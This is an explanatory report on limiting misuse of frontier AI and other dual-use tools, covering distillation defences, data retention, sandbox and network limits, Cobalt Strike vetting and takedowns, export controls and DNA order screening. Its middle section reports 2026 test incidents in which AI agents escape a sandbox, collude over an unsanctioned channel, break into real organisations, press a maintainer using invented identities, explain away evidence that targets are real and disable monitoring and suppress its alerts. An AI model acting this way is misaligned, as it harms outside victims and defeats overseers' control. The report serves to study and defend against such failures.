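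With Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead removed a feature that distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning. Developers whose accounts were created on or after 1 September can't edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's thinking. Distillers can't get round this limit by opening new accounts, as they can with a cap. But Anthropic exempted existing accounts at first to avoid disrupting customers' software, so distillers could keep using the feature on any old accounts they still had. Anthropic said the change would apply to everyone on future models.

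### What legitimate users pay

Customers who rely most on a model are the most likely to reach a cap. McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, reports that subscribers noticed much lower limits after 1 December. The cut may have had nothing to do with misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscription plans for only two weeks and then charge for it separately, because the company was unsure whether it had enough computing power. Providers rarely have to say how much of a cap is for security and how much is for saving capacity, so customers can't easily judge whether the cap is justified.

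Monitoring for distillation creates a different problem, because legitimate customers can look like distillers. A start-up that buys a subscription to finish an urgent project may use its full allowance on the first day. A researcher may send thousands of similar questions to test a model. If the provider bans such a customer, the customer at least knows about it and can appeal.

But the US agencies also recommend that providers subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the changes could include shallower reasoning, and the provider would not tell the account holder. This closely resembles the hidden limit on AI-development requests that Anthropic abandoned two days after launching Fable 5. The Next Web raises the same objection here, that wrongly flagged customers couldn't tell their answers were worse. The changes may not fool distillers for long,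 since the advisory says they have sophisticated methods for checking answer quality and detecting such countermeasures.

Businesses also lose privacy, because a provider can find patterns across requests only if it keeps records of them. The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June for Mythos-class models also covers Fable 5, even when customers reach it through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases and not to train Claude on it. Thirty days is a compromise even for security, because by the end of a 45-day campaign like Alibaba's, the records of the first 15 days would normally be gone.

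Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the retention period matches the 30 days in the White House's voluntary framework for vetting models, and warns customers about possible government access. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the framework covers access to unreleased models, not to customers' records. A bank or hospital could still reasonably worry about leaving confidential prompts with an outside company for a month.

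Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that lets customers store the records themselves. It developed the system with more than 100 customers and says it can still detect and respond to misuse. If a person needs to examine the records, the customer's own staff do so by default.

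This improves privacy considerably, but it makes Anthropic rely more on the customer. A company may be slow to report misuse by its own employees, and staff who see only their own company's records can't recognise a campaign spread across several customers. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so for them Anthropic has temporarily given up the records it began keeping in June to catch attacks spread over many requests.

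## Limits on tools and network access: the security-test incidents of 2026

Tool limits set which programs an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) may run, which passwords and access keys it may use, and which internet addresses it may contact. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Those tests are some of the best evidence on how well tool limits hold.

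### Barriers and instructions

Some tool limits work from outside the model. If the agent's machine has no network connection, the model can still write a command to contact a website, but the command fails. The same happens if the agent has no key to a database, or if its software waits for a person's approval and the person refuses. Companies usually combine such barriers in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

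Other limits exist only as text. When a developer tells the model not to use the internet but leaves the connection open, the limit holds only if the model follows the instruction. A statement such as "you have no internet access" is weaker still, because it doesn't forbid anything. If it turns out to be false, what happens next depends on how the model interprets the contradiction.

An external barrier, unlike a classifier or a limit by subject, works without any judgment of intent. In the earlier example of a tester with permission to attack one hospital but not another, a network rule that allows connections only to the first hospital's address blocks an attack on the second, whatever the tester's reasons.

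### Three groups of incidents

All the incidents happened during tests of how well models could attack computers. The testers had switched off or reduced safeguards that normally protect the public versions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended limit | No internet use except to install software | No internet use | Open internet, with no stated prohibitions |
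| Barrier outside the model | A sandbox, which agents got out of | None that worked, because of a misconfiguration | None on internet use; a sandbox around AISI's own systems |
| What happened | Break-ins at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI | Break-ins at several organisations | 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations |
| How testers noticed | A security alert, after earlier signs | A search of old records | A security alert |
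| Main changes | Stronger isolation, required monitoring | Checks before each run, monitoring that blocks actions | Narrower internet access, live monitoring |

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents' network access was limited to installing software packages through an internal service. But that service could reach the internet and had previously unknown flaws. Agents got out through it and searched for the test's answers.

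OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained passwords and some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July.

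One of OpenAI's teams saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI rebuilt the service by 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access in its timeline.

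The difficulty of the tasks contributed. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

OpenAI also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The stricter controls have slowed the company's research. In August, Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

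**Anthropic's misconfigured tests.** OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

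An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and neither company knew that the connection was open. The four incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database.
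- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, because the models had wrongly been told that everything was simulated. It changed its view after more analysis showed that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Text can therefore restrain an agent, but how well depends on the model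 and the wording.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to check the sandbox before every test. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming there is no access. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable.

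AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs: nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

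In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

The rate is far higher than in Anthropic's tests, but the two rates are not comparable. All the AISI agents had open internet access, and some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. Later agents also reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

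AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong the sandbox was.

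### What carries over to ordinary use

Most customers don't ask a model to attack anything, and the models they use have more safeguards than the tested models had. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. When OpenAI repeated its test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three of Anthropic's main incidents. The classifiers that check risky actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two of them.

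These results are encouraging, but the companies produced them after studying the incidents, and the next incident may look different. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It reviews the model's reasoning after the event, and that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

The models' skill and persistence do carry over from the tests to deployment, and so does the risk of a badly configured sandbox. Customers with trusted access to Mythos 5 work under the conditions closest to those of the tests, because they also use the model without its hacking classifiers. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing containment guidance for them.

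### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the company a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

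Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). He also described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's claims are allegations, but the early warnings that OpenAI itself described will probably help California argue that the company could have acted sooner.

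The complaint also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If an agent can change a barrier, as these agents could, the barrier is no longer external to it.

### What agents can reach by default

Coding agents for ordinary customers start with quite different network limits.

| Product | Default network access |
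|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, on the user's machine | Off |
| Codex, on OpenAI's machines | On while the system installs software, then off when the agent starts |
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | No sandbox until the user turns it on |
| Claude Code, on Anthropic's machines | Software libraries and other listed addresses only |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | A recommended list of addresses |

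On a user's machine, the operating system enforces Codex's limits, so they apply regardless of what the model writes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate approval policy, under which Codex asks for approval before using the network or editing files outside the project. When Codex searches the web, it normally reads stored copies of pages instead of live ones, which reduces its exposure to hidden instructions. On OpenAI's machines, the system removes passwords and keys before the agent starts.

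Anthropic says Claude Code's optional sandbox limits the commands Claude runs, but not its built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. The sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, where users need to install a Linux layer first. On Linux, they may have to install two extra packages.

One drawback of these limits is that they interrupt users. Claude Code's sandbox asks for approval the first time a command needs a new address, but it lets many other commands run without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents this as a main advantage of setting the boundaries in advance. The software company TrueFoundry cites an internal Anthropic figure of 84 percent fewer permission prompts with the sandbox. At that rate, someone who would otherwise see 50 prompts a day would see 8, and would be more likely to read them.

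Blocked connections can also make a task fail, because an agent may need a software library or a customer's own server that isn't on the list of allowed addresses. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that finding the right addresses may take "some trial and error." In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, an October 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Codex still blocked addresses outside an allowlist after they had chosen full access, though one complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. GitHub's Copilot makes such failures visible by adding a warning to its proposed code change when the firewall blocks a request (GitHub, 2025).

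### Are tool limits the easiest to enforce?

The argument for tool limits is that a missing connection blocks every request that needs it, however cleverly the request is worded. The 2026 incidents only partly support this. OpenAI's tests were the only ones in which agents faced a working network barrier, and the agents got through it. But incidents become public because something failed, so they make barriers look weaker than they are. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources.

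A barrier can work regardless of the agent's intent, but only if it has no flaws that the agent can find. Models that cross a hacking threshold are good at finding flaws, so a sandbox that contains today's model may not contain its successor. OpenAI is therefore adding controls so that compromising one service no longer gives access to the internet. Two barriers that each fail in one run in 1,000 would both fail in one run in a million if their failures were independent, but in practice the same mistake can disable both.

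Misconfiguration is a more ordinary danger, and it can go unnoticed for months, as with Anthropic's January incident, which came to light only in August. Customers can make similar mistakes. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default runs commands without it. Administrators can make it shut down instead, which is safer but stops the work.

The list of permitted services can also be too broad. OpenAI's optional preset for Codex contains about 70 addresses, including GitHub and PyPI, a public library of Python software. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, and the AISI agent approached the software project on GitHub. An agent restricted to that list could still reach both services. Customers can limit Codex to fetching data, which would block many harmful actions, but an agent often has to send data to publish finished code. Anthropic warns that data the agent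 can read can leak through any permitted network route. Once a service is on the list, someone or something still has to judge the intent behind each use of it.

The most serious weakness of these limits is that customers often control them. All three companies let customers loosen at least some limits, and businesses that connect their own tools set their own. A criminal who wants an agent to attack a company will give it internet access. The tool limit then barely hinders the attacker, and the provider has to rely on its classifiers and the model's refusals.

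Tool limits are therefore easiest to enforce when the person who sets them wants them to hold. They can protect a hospital from its own agent's mistakes, or from instructions an outsider has hidden in a web page. They protect much less against the malicious users that most risk thresholds are about, unless the provider runs the tools itself and refuses to let customers loosen the limits.

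## Vetting buyers of hacking tools: Cobalt Strike and export controls

Sellers of hacking software had to deal with malicious customers long before AI developers did. One of the best-documented cases is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate a skilled attacker inside a client's network and find out whether the client would notice. The tester runs a component called Beacon on a computer in the network and sends it commands from an outside server. A criminal can use the same two components to spread through a hospital's network and install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

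Cobalt Strike is dual use by design. Fortra, the US company that sells it, writes that it is meant to "differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates."

### Checks before the sale

Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deception. It checks foreign customers against US lists of prohibited buyers, and considers where each customer is and whether they have a plausible use for Cobalt Strike. Only approved customers can download it, and some must sign a statement about how they will use it. Fortra also makes the trial version worse at avoiding detection, and the licensed version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates.

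These checks have stopped at least one impostor. Strategic Cyber LLC, the original maker of Cobalt Strike, once received a trial request from an apparent detective in a small-town police department. The department was genuine and the detective's identity raised no concerns, but the company refused because it couldn't see why the department would need such a tool. A few days later, an oddly worded message arrived from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier." The company realised that the address matched a model of internet-connected copier, concluded that someone had hacked the department, and phoned to warn it.

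A richer attacker can pay someone with a plausible need to buy the tool for them. Krebs on Security (2022) describes leaked chats showing that Conti, a ransomware group, spent $60,000 and several months getting a valid licence. About half paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the group. Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021, so the purchase cost about 0.03 percent of a year's revenue. Vetting raised C, the cost of the bypass in the deterrence test, but by far too little to deter Conti.

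Some rivals are stricter. MDSec, which makes a similar tool called Nighthawk, doesn't let customers run trial copies on their own machines because it considers this one of the most likely ways for a product to leak. It also sets a price and a minimum number of seats that deter all but established testing teams. This makes vetting easier but shuts out small firms and independent testers, even honest ones.

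### Copies that need no seller

Many criminals never deal with Fortra, because they use cracked copies, from which somebody has removed the licence check. According to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, Cobalt Strike looks for a valid licence file when it starts and once a day after that. But the check runs on the user's own computer, and the program contacts Fortra only for updates. Anyone able to alter the program can remove the check, and Fortra then cannot switch that copy off.

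The security company ReliaQuest explains that attackers crack the trial version of Cobalt Strike and remove the giveaways its makers built in, such as a harmless test file that antivirus programs recognise. It also found a Telegram channel for sharing information about cracked copies. The *2025 Year in Review* (2026) from Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers' servers, adds that leaked Cobalt Strike source code has been available for years. Newer versions get out too. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* describes suspicious servers that ran a version released only in July 2024 and used web addresses imitating well-known brands.

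Criminals have misused Cobalt Strike more often than the company suggested in March 2021. Its statement, published as Cobalt Strike (2021), accepted that the product would "inevitably" be misappropriated, but only "occasionally." Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also counted attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years.

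### Taking down the servers

Since Fortra couldn't disable the copies, it targeted the servers that controlled them. On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take servers offline, cutting the criminals' connection to infected computers. SecurityWeek reports that the companies sued 16 people whose real names they didn't know. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again and planned to keep disrupting their servers.

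Police joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, which ended with a week of action from 24 to 28 June 2024, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). The UK's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, says it targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of those instances (86 percent) were offline.

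Some of those servers would probably have disappeared that week anyway. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025), based on a month of internet scans, found that Cobalt Strike servers stayed online for a median of five days. The servers that police flagged may have lasted longer than most, so the operation could still account for most of the 593. But an attacker who loses a server keeps the software and can rent another machine.

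Evidence from other takedowns suggests that a second round may achieve less than the first. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied police seizures of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The first wave cut visits to the seized sites by 80 to 90 percent. After the second wave, visits to sites that had come back fell by 70 percent, but they recovered quickly after two weeks. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) likewise concluded that law enforcement action often had only a temporary effect.

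Fortra has tried to avoid this by sending takedown notices continuously. In its March 2025 statement *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, Fortra reported that the average time between detecting a server and taking it down was now less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Some attacks move faster than that. In one 2025 case described in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, a ransomware group was at work in the victim's network about 70 minutes after the first infection.

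### What an 80 percent fall measures

In the same statement, Fortra says that unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80 percent in two years. It did not publish the underlying counts or its method. Fortra can't see an unused copy on a criminal's disk, so it presumably counts running copies that its scans can recognise. That count would also fall if attackers hid their servers better, and Recorded Future describes ready-made settings that disguise Cobalt Strike's traffic as ordinary web browsing.

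Figures from other companies help to check the claim. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, reported in its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) that Beacon fell to fourth place in 2025 after five years as the malware it saw most often. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), like Recorded Future's, counts the servers that control attack tools.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
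|---|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies seen | No figure given | 80% lower after two years |
| Mandiant, as reported by Help Net Security | Share of investigations involving Beacon | Over 25% in 2021 | 2% in 2025 |
| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike's share of attack-tool servers | About two-thirds in 2024 | Just over half in 2025 |
| Bridewell | Cobalt Strike's share of attack-tool servers | 42% in 2024 | 38.4% in 2025 |

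All four figures show a decline, but by very different amounts. Mandiant's comes closest to measuring harm because it counts real break-ins, and it shows a large decline. However, it starts in 2021, two years before the court order, so other causes may explain part of the decline. Recorded Future attributes the drop in its figure partly to tracking more rival tools, and says that detections of Cobalt Strike itself declined only slightly. Its count also includes servers that honest testers use, which no takedown should remove.

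Bridewell's server numbers are less reliable. One chapter reports 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, at least 34 percent fewer than the year before. Another gives a 2025 total above 6,000, which would mean little or no decline.

Cobalt Strike also remains easy to bring back. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* shows that one network went from a single Cobalt Strike host on 1 December 2025 to 407 on 15 December, then to none a week later. Recorded Future's (2026) report on the first half of 2026 still lists Beacon among the tools most often associated with what attackers do after breaking in.

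### Where attackers went

Attackers have plenty of substitutes for Cobalt Strike. Sliver, a free open-source program with similar functions, rose from about 15 percent of the attack-tool servers Bridewell tracked in 2024 to 23.2 percent in 2025. The ransomware groups Nitrogen and HellCat used it. AdaptixC2, a newer tool, had a small share of the servers over 2025 as a whole, but from October to December Bridewell found more servers running it than running either Havoc or Brute Ratel, two better-known rivals. Its users included the ransomware groups Akira and Fog.

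The rise in Sliver's share may exaggerate the switch from Cobalt Strike. Bridewell tracked more than 15,000 servers in 2024, so Sliver's 15% share was about 2,250 servers. In 2025 Bridewell tracked 10,272 servers, of which 2,381 ran Sliver. The number of Sliver servers hardly changed, and Sliver's share grew mainly because the total shrank. If the totals are comparable, which is uncertain given Bridewell's conflicting counts, few of the missing Cobalt Strike servers became Sliver servers that year.

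Attackers may instead have moved to methods that these counts don't capture. Mandiant reports that criminals and spies avoid detection by abusing legitimate tools and the functions built into a victim's systems. An intruder who works this way may not need an attack-tool server.

Ransomware attacks have continued without Cobalt Strike. Ransomware accounted for 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, while Cobalt Strike's Beacon appeared in 2 percent. If both percentages cover the same investigations, about 85 percent of the ransomware cases did not involve Beacon, even if every Beacon case was a ransomware case. The takedowns may well have made one tool less useful to criminals, but these figures don't show that they prevented attacks.

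Vetting buyers can't control access to most substitutes for Cobalt Strike, because most of the top 20 tools in Recorded Future's ranking are fully or partly open source. Vetting also didn't keep criminals from getting Brute Ratel, a commercial rival that leaked as Cobalt Strike did.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Fortra vets buyers partly because US export law restricts which foreign customers it can supply. Governments have also tried to control hacking tools as a class through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. In December 2013, amid concern that repressive governments were buying Western spyware, the members added items connected with "intrusion software." This is, roughly, software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections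 to take or change data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions.

The members controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology alarmed security researchers because technology includes technical knowledge. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's product and writes code to prove that an attacker could use it. Explaining to the company how the code works could count as exporting technology for intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence first.

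In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required an export licence for every country except Canada. The department would normally have refused licences for tools that exploit unknown flaws. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States could also have required a licence, under the deemed export rule that later complicated the order on Claude Fable 5. The department received nearly 300 comments, many warning that the rule would obstruct research and emergency response. The same year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to comply with Wassenaar controls.

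The government dropped the draft and reopened negotiations with the other members. Katie Moussouris, who criticised the Fable 5 order in 2026, advised the US delegation. In December 2017, the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, so the Texas researcher could warn the German company without a licence under these controls.

The US rule that took effect in March 2022 is much narrower than the draft. A broad exception lets companies sell most of the controlled tools to most countries without a licence. They still need one for many customers in countries such as China and Russia. The exception also doesn't apply if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission. This is the right distinction, but the seller has to judge it from what the customer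 reveals, and a front company like Conti's would reveal very little.

Cobalt Strike's classification, 5D002.c.1, belongs to the older US controls on encryption software, so Fortra's export duties don't depend on the 2013 additions. Older controls made things harder for honest users too. Rapid7 (2015), which owns the testing tool Metasploit, had to set up new systems for handling licence requests because of export restrictions on its trial versions, and it warned that it might deny some requests from outside the United States and Canada. The US had not yet adopted the intrusion-software controls, so these restrictions must have come from other export rules. Metasploit's core is free and open source, so an attacker whom Rapid7 turned away could use that version instead.

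Most of the evidence that export licensing affects spyware sales comes from individual companies. In 2016, Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team, which then needed separate approval for sales outside the European Union. In 2023, after FinFisher, another spyware maker, had closed, German prosecutors charged four of its former executives with selling to Turkey without a licence. Licensing allowed the authorities to restrict Hacking Team's exports and prosecute FinFisher's former executives, but in both cases they acted only after outsiders had exposed the companies' dealings.

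Requiring a licence also achieves little when the government approves of the sale. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but has its own export controls, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. The United States restricted American exports to NSO in November 2021, but Recorded Future still reported rising use of commercial spyware on phones in 2025. Use might have grown faster without export controls, but we can't tell from these cases.

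### How hosted models differ

Fortra needed a court order and the cooperation of internet providers to interrupt copies of Cobalt Strike it could not switch off, whereas the provider of a hosted model can close an account. A front company could still pass the identity checks that AI companies now use for security customers, but the provider can watch what the customer does afterwards. Fortra could not see how Conti used its licensed copy, although the embedded identifier might have helped investigators trace the copy once they had recovered a file. A model provider might notice a small testing firm suddenly asking for help with dozens of unrelated hospitals, if it keeps records and somebody examines them.

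Repeated enforcement can also hinder attackers more when the product is hosted. An attacker who loses a Cobalt Strike server can set up another with the same cracked copy, but one who loses an account with access to the strongest hacking models has to find another approved organisation to pay, deceive or steal from. Each new attempt gives the provider another chance to catch them. Ordinary accounts are much easier to replace, as the campaigns to copy Claude showed.

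Attackers can still move to open-weight models, much as Cobalt Strike users can move to Sliver. If an AI company records less misuse, attackers may have switched models rather than stopped. The 80 percent drop that Fortra reported is hard to interpret for the same reason.

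## Controlling access to dangerous biology: DNA orders and licensed pathogens

Companies that make synthetic DNA also vet their buyers, but they know more about each sale than Fortra does. The customer submits the sequence of chemical letters that the DNA should contain, and the company can read it before it makes or ships anything. The United States goes further for the most dangerous pathogens, licensing the laboratories that keep them and running background checks on the people who handle them.

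Biologists order synthetic DNA every day for vaccines, diagnostic tests and basic research. It became a security concern in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA and a published sequence, without starting from a live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant the work as a warning.

### How a DNA maker checks an order

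DNA makers check both the sequence and the customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how both checks developed. Software first compares the order with databases of known genes and the proteins they produce. If the order resembles part of a listed pathogen or toxin, a human expert reviews it and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more information about the customer.

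To check a customer, the company first collects a name, an institution and a delivery address and compares them with government lists of prohibited buyers. For DNA from a regulated pathogen, the company should also confirm independently that the customer is genuine and ask what the DNA is for. Warning signs include an unusual payment method and a project that doesn't fit the customer's job.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, wrote these steps into a protocol. Its members promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories and to keep screening records for at least eight years.

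The hardest technical question is which sequences the screening software should flag. A dangerous bacterium has thousands of genes, and most of them do ordinary jobs that harmless bacteria also need. If the software flags every gene found only in a listed pathogen, it stops a lot of harmless research. If it flags only genes known to cause disease, it may miss one whose role nobody has discovered. US guidance took the broader approach in 2010 and 2023, then switched to the narrower one in 2024.

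Confidentiality also complicates screening. An order can reveal what a drug company is working on, and a database of dangerous sequences could help someone choose a weapon. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares the order with the database while both are encrypted, so neither side sees the other's data.

### Who sets the rules

For most of the past two decades, companies in most countries screened DNA orders voluntarily. In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to have a small piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The US government published its first guidance in 2010 and tightened it in 2023, but neither version was compulsory.

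The Biden administration then tried to use research funding to make screening compulsory. From April 2025, federally funded scientists would have had to buy from companies that said they followed a set of screening rules. President Trump withdrew those rules in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within about three months, but it arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, some American researchers told Epstein and colleagues they weren't sure which guidance still applied.

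The replacement, published on 5 November 2026, is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify customers, and report suspicious orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

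The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. This safeguard resembles Cobalt Strike's licence check, which criminals were able to remove because it ran on their own computers. NIST will therefore have to consider whether a determined owner could alter the machine.

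| Place | Rule | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buy only from approved suppliers that screen orders and customers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Published in November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 |
| Britain | Verify every customer, and check that buyers of dangerous sequences have a legitimate use | Nobody, since it is guidance | Published in October 2024 |
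| European Union | Screen orders and verify buyers of dangerous sequences and benchtop machines | Companies selling these products | Proposed in December 2025, still under debate in June 2026 |
| France | Controls on certain pieces of DNA from listed pathogens | Companies supplying French customers | In force |

The European rules are part of a much larger bill, the Biotech Act, so disputes over unrelated provisions can delay them. In June, ministers were divided over how long drug companies should keep their monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

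The biggest gap in the American policy is that companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, relays further criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

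Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The industry mostly wants this. In June, makers of synthetic DNA and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if an American law passes, foreign companies may also start screening to keep their American customers, without any treaty.

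### The 1918 influenza test

The best-known test of these checks involved the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in and after 1918. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of DNA related to the virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym, had no record of influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that a skilled person could have produced the virus from the combined pieces. The researchers checked this conclusion using harmless DNA and didn't produce the virus.

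Only one of the 36 companies asked for evidence that the customer was authorised. It asked because it had noticed that the researchers were also ordering DNA for the toxin ricin. It raised no concern about the influenza DNA.

Membership in the industry consortium made little visible difference: 12 of 13 members shipped, as did 24 of 25 non-members. The researchers didn't test both groups in quite the same way, however.

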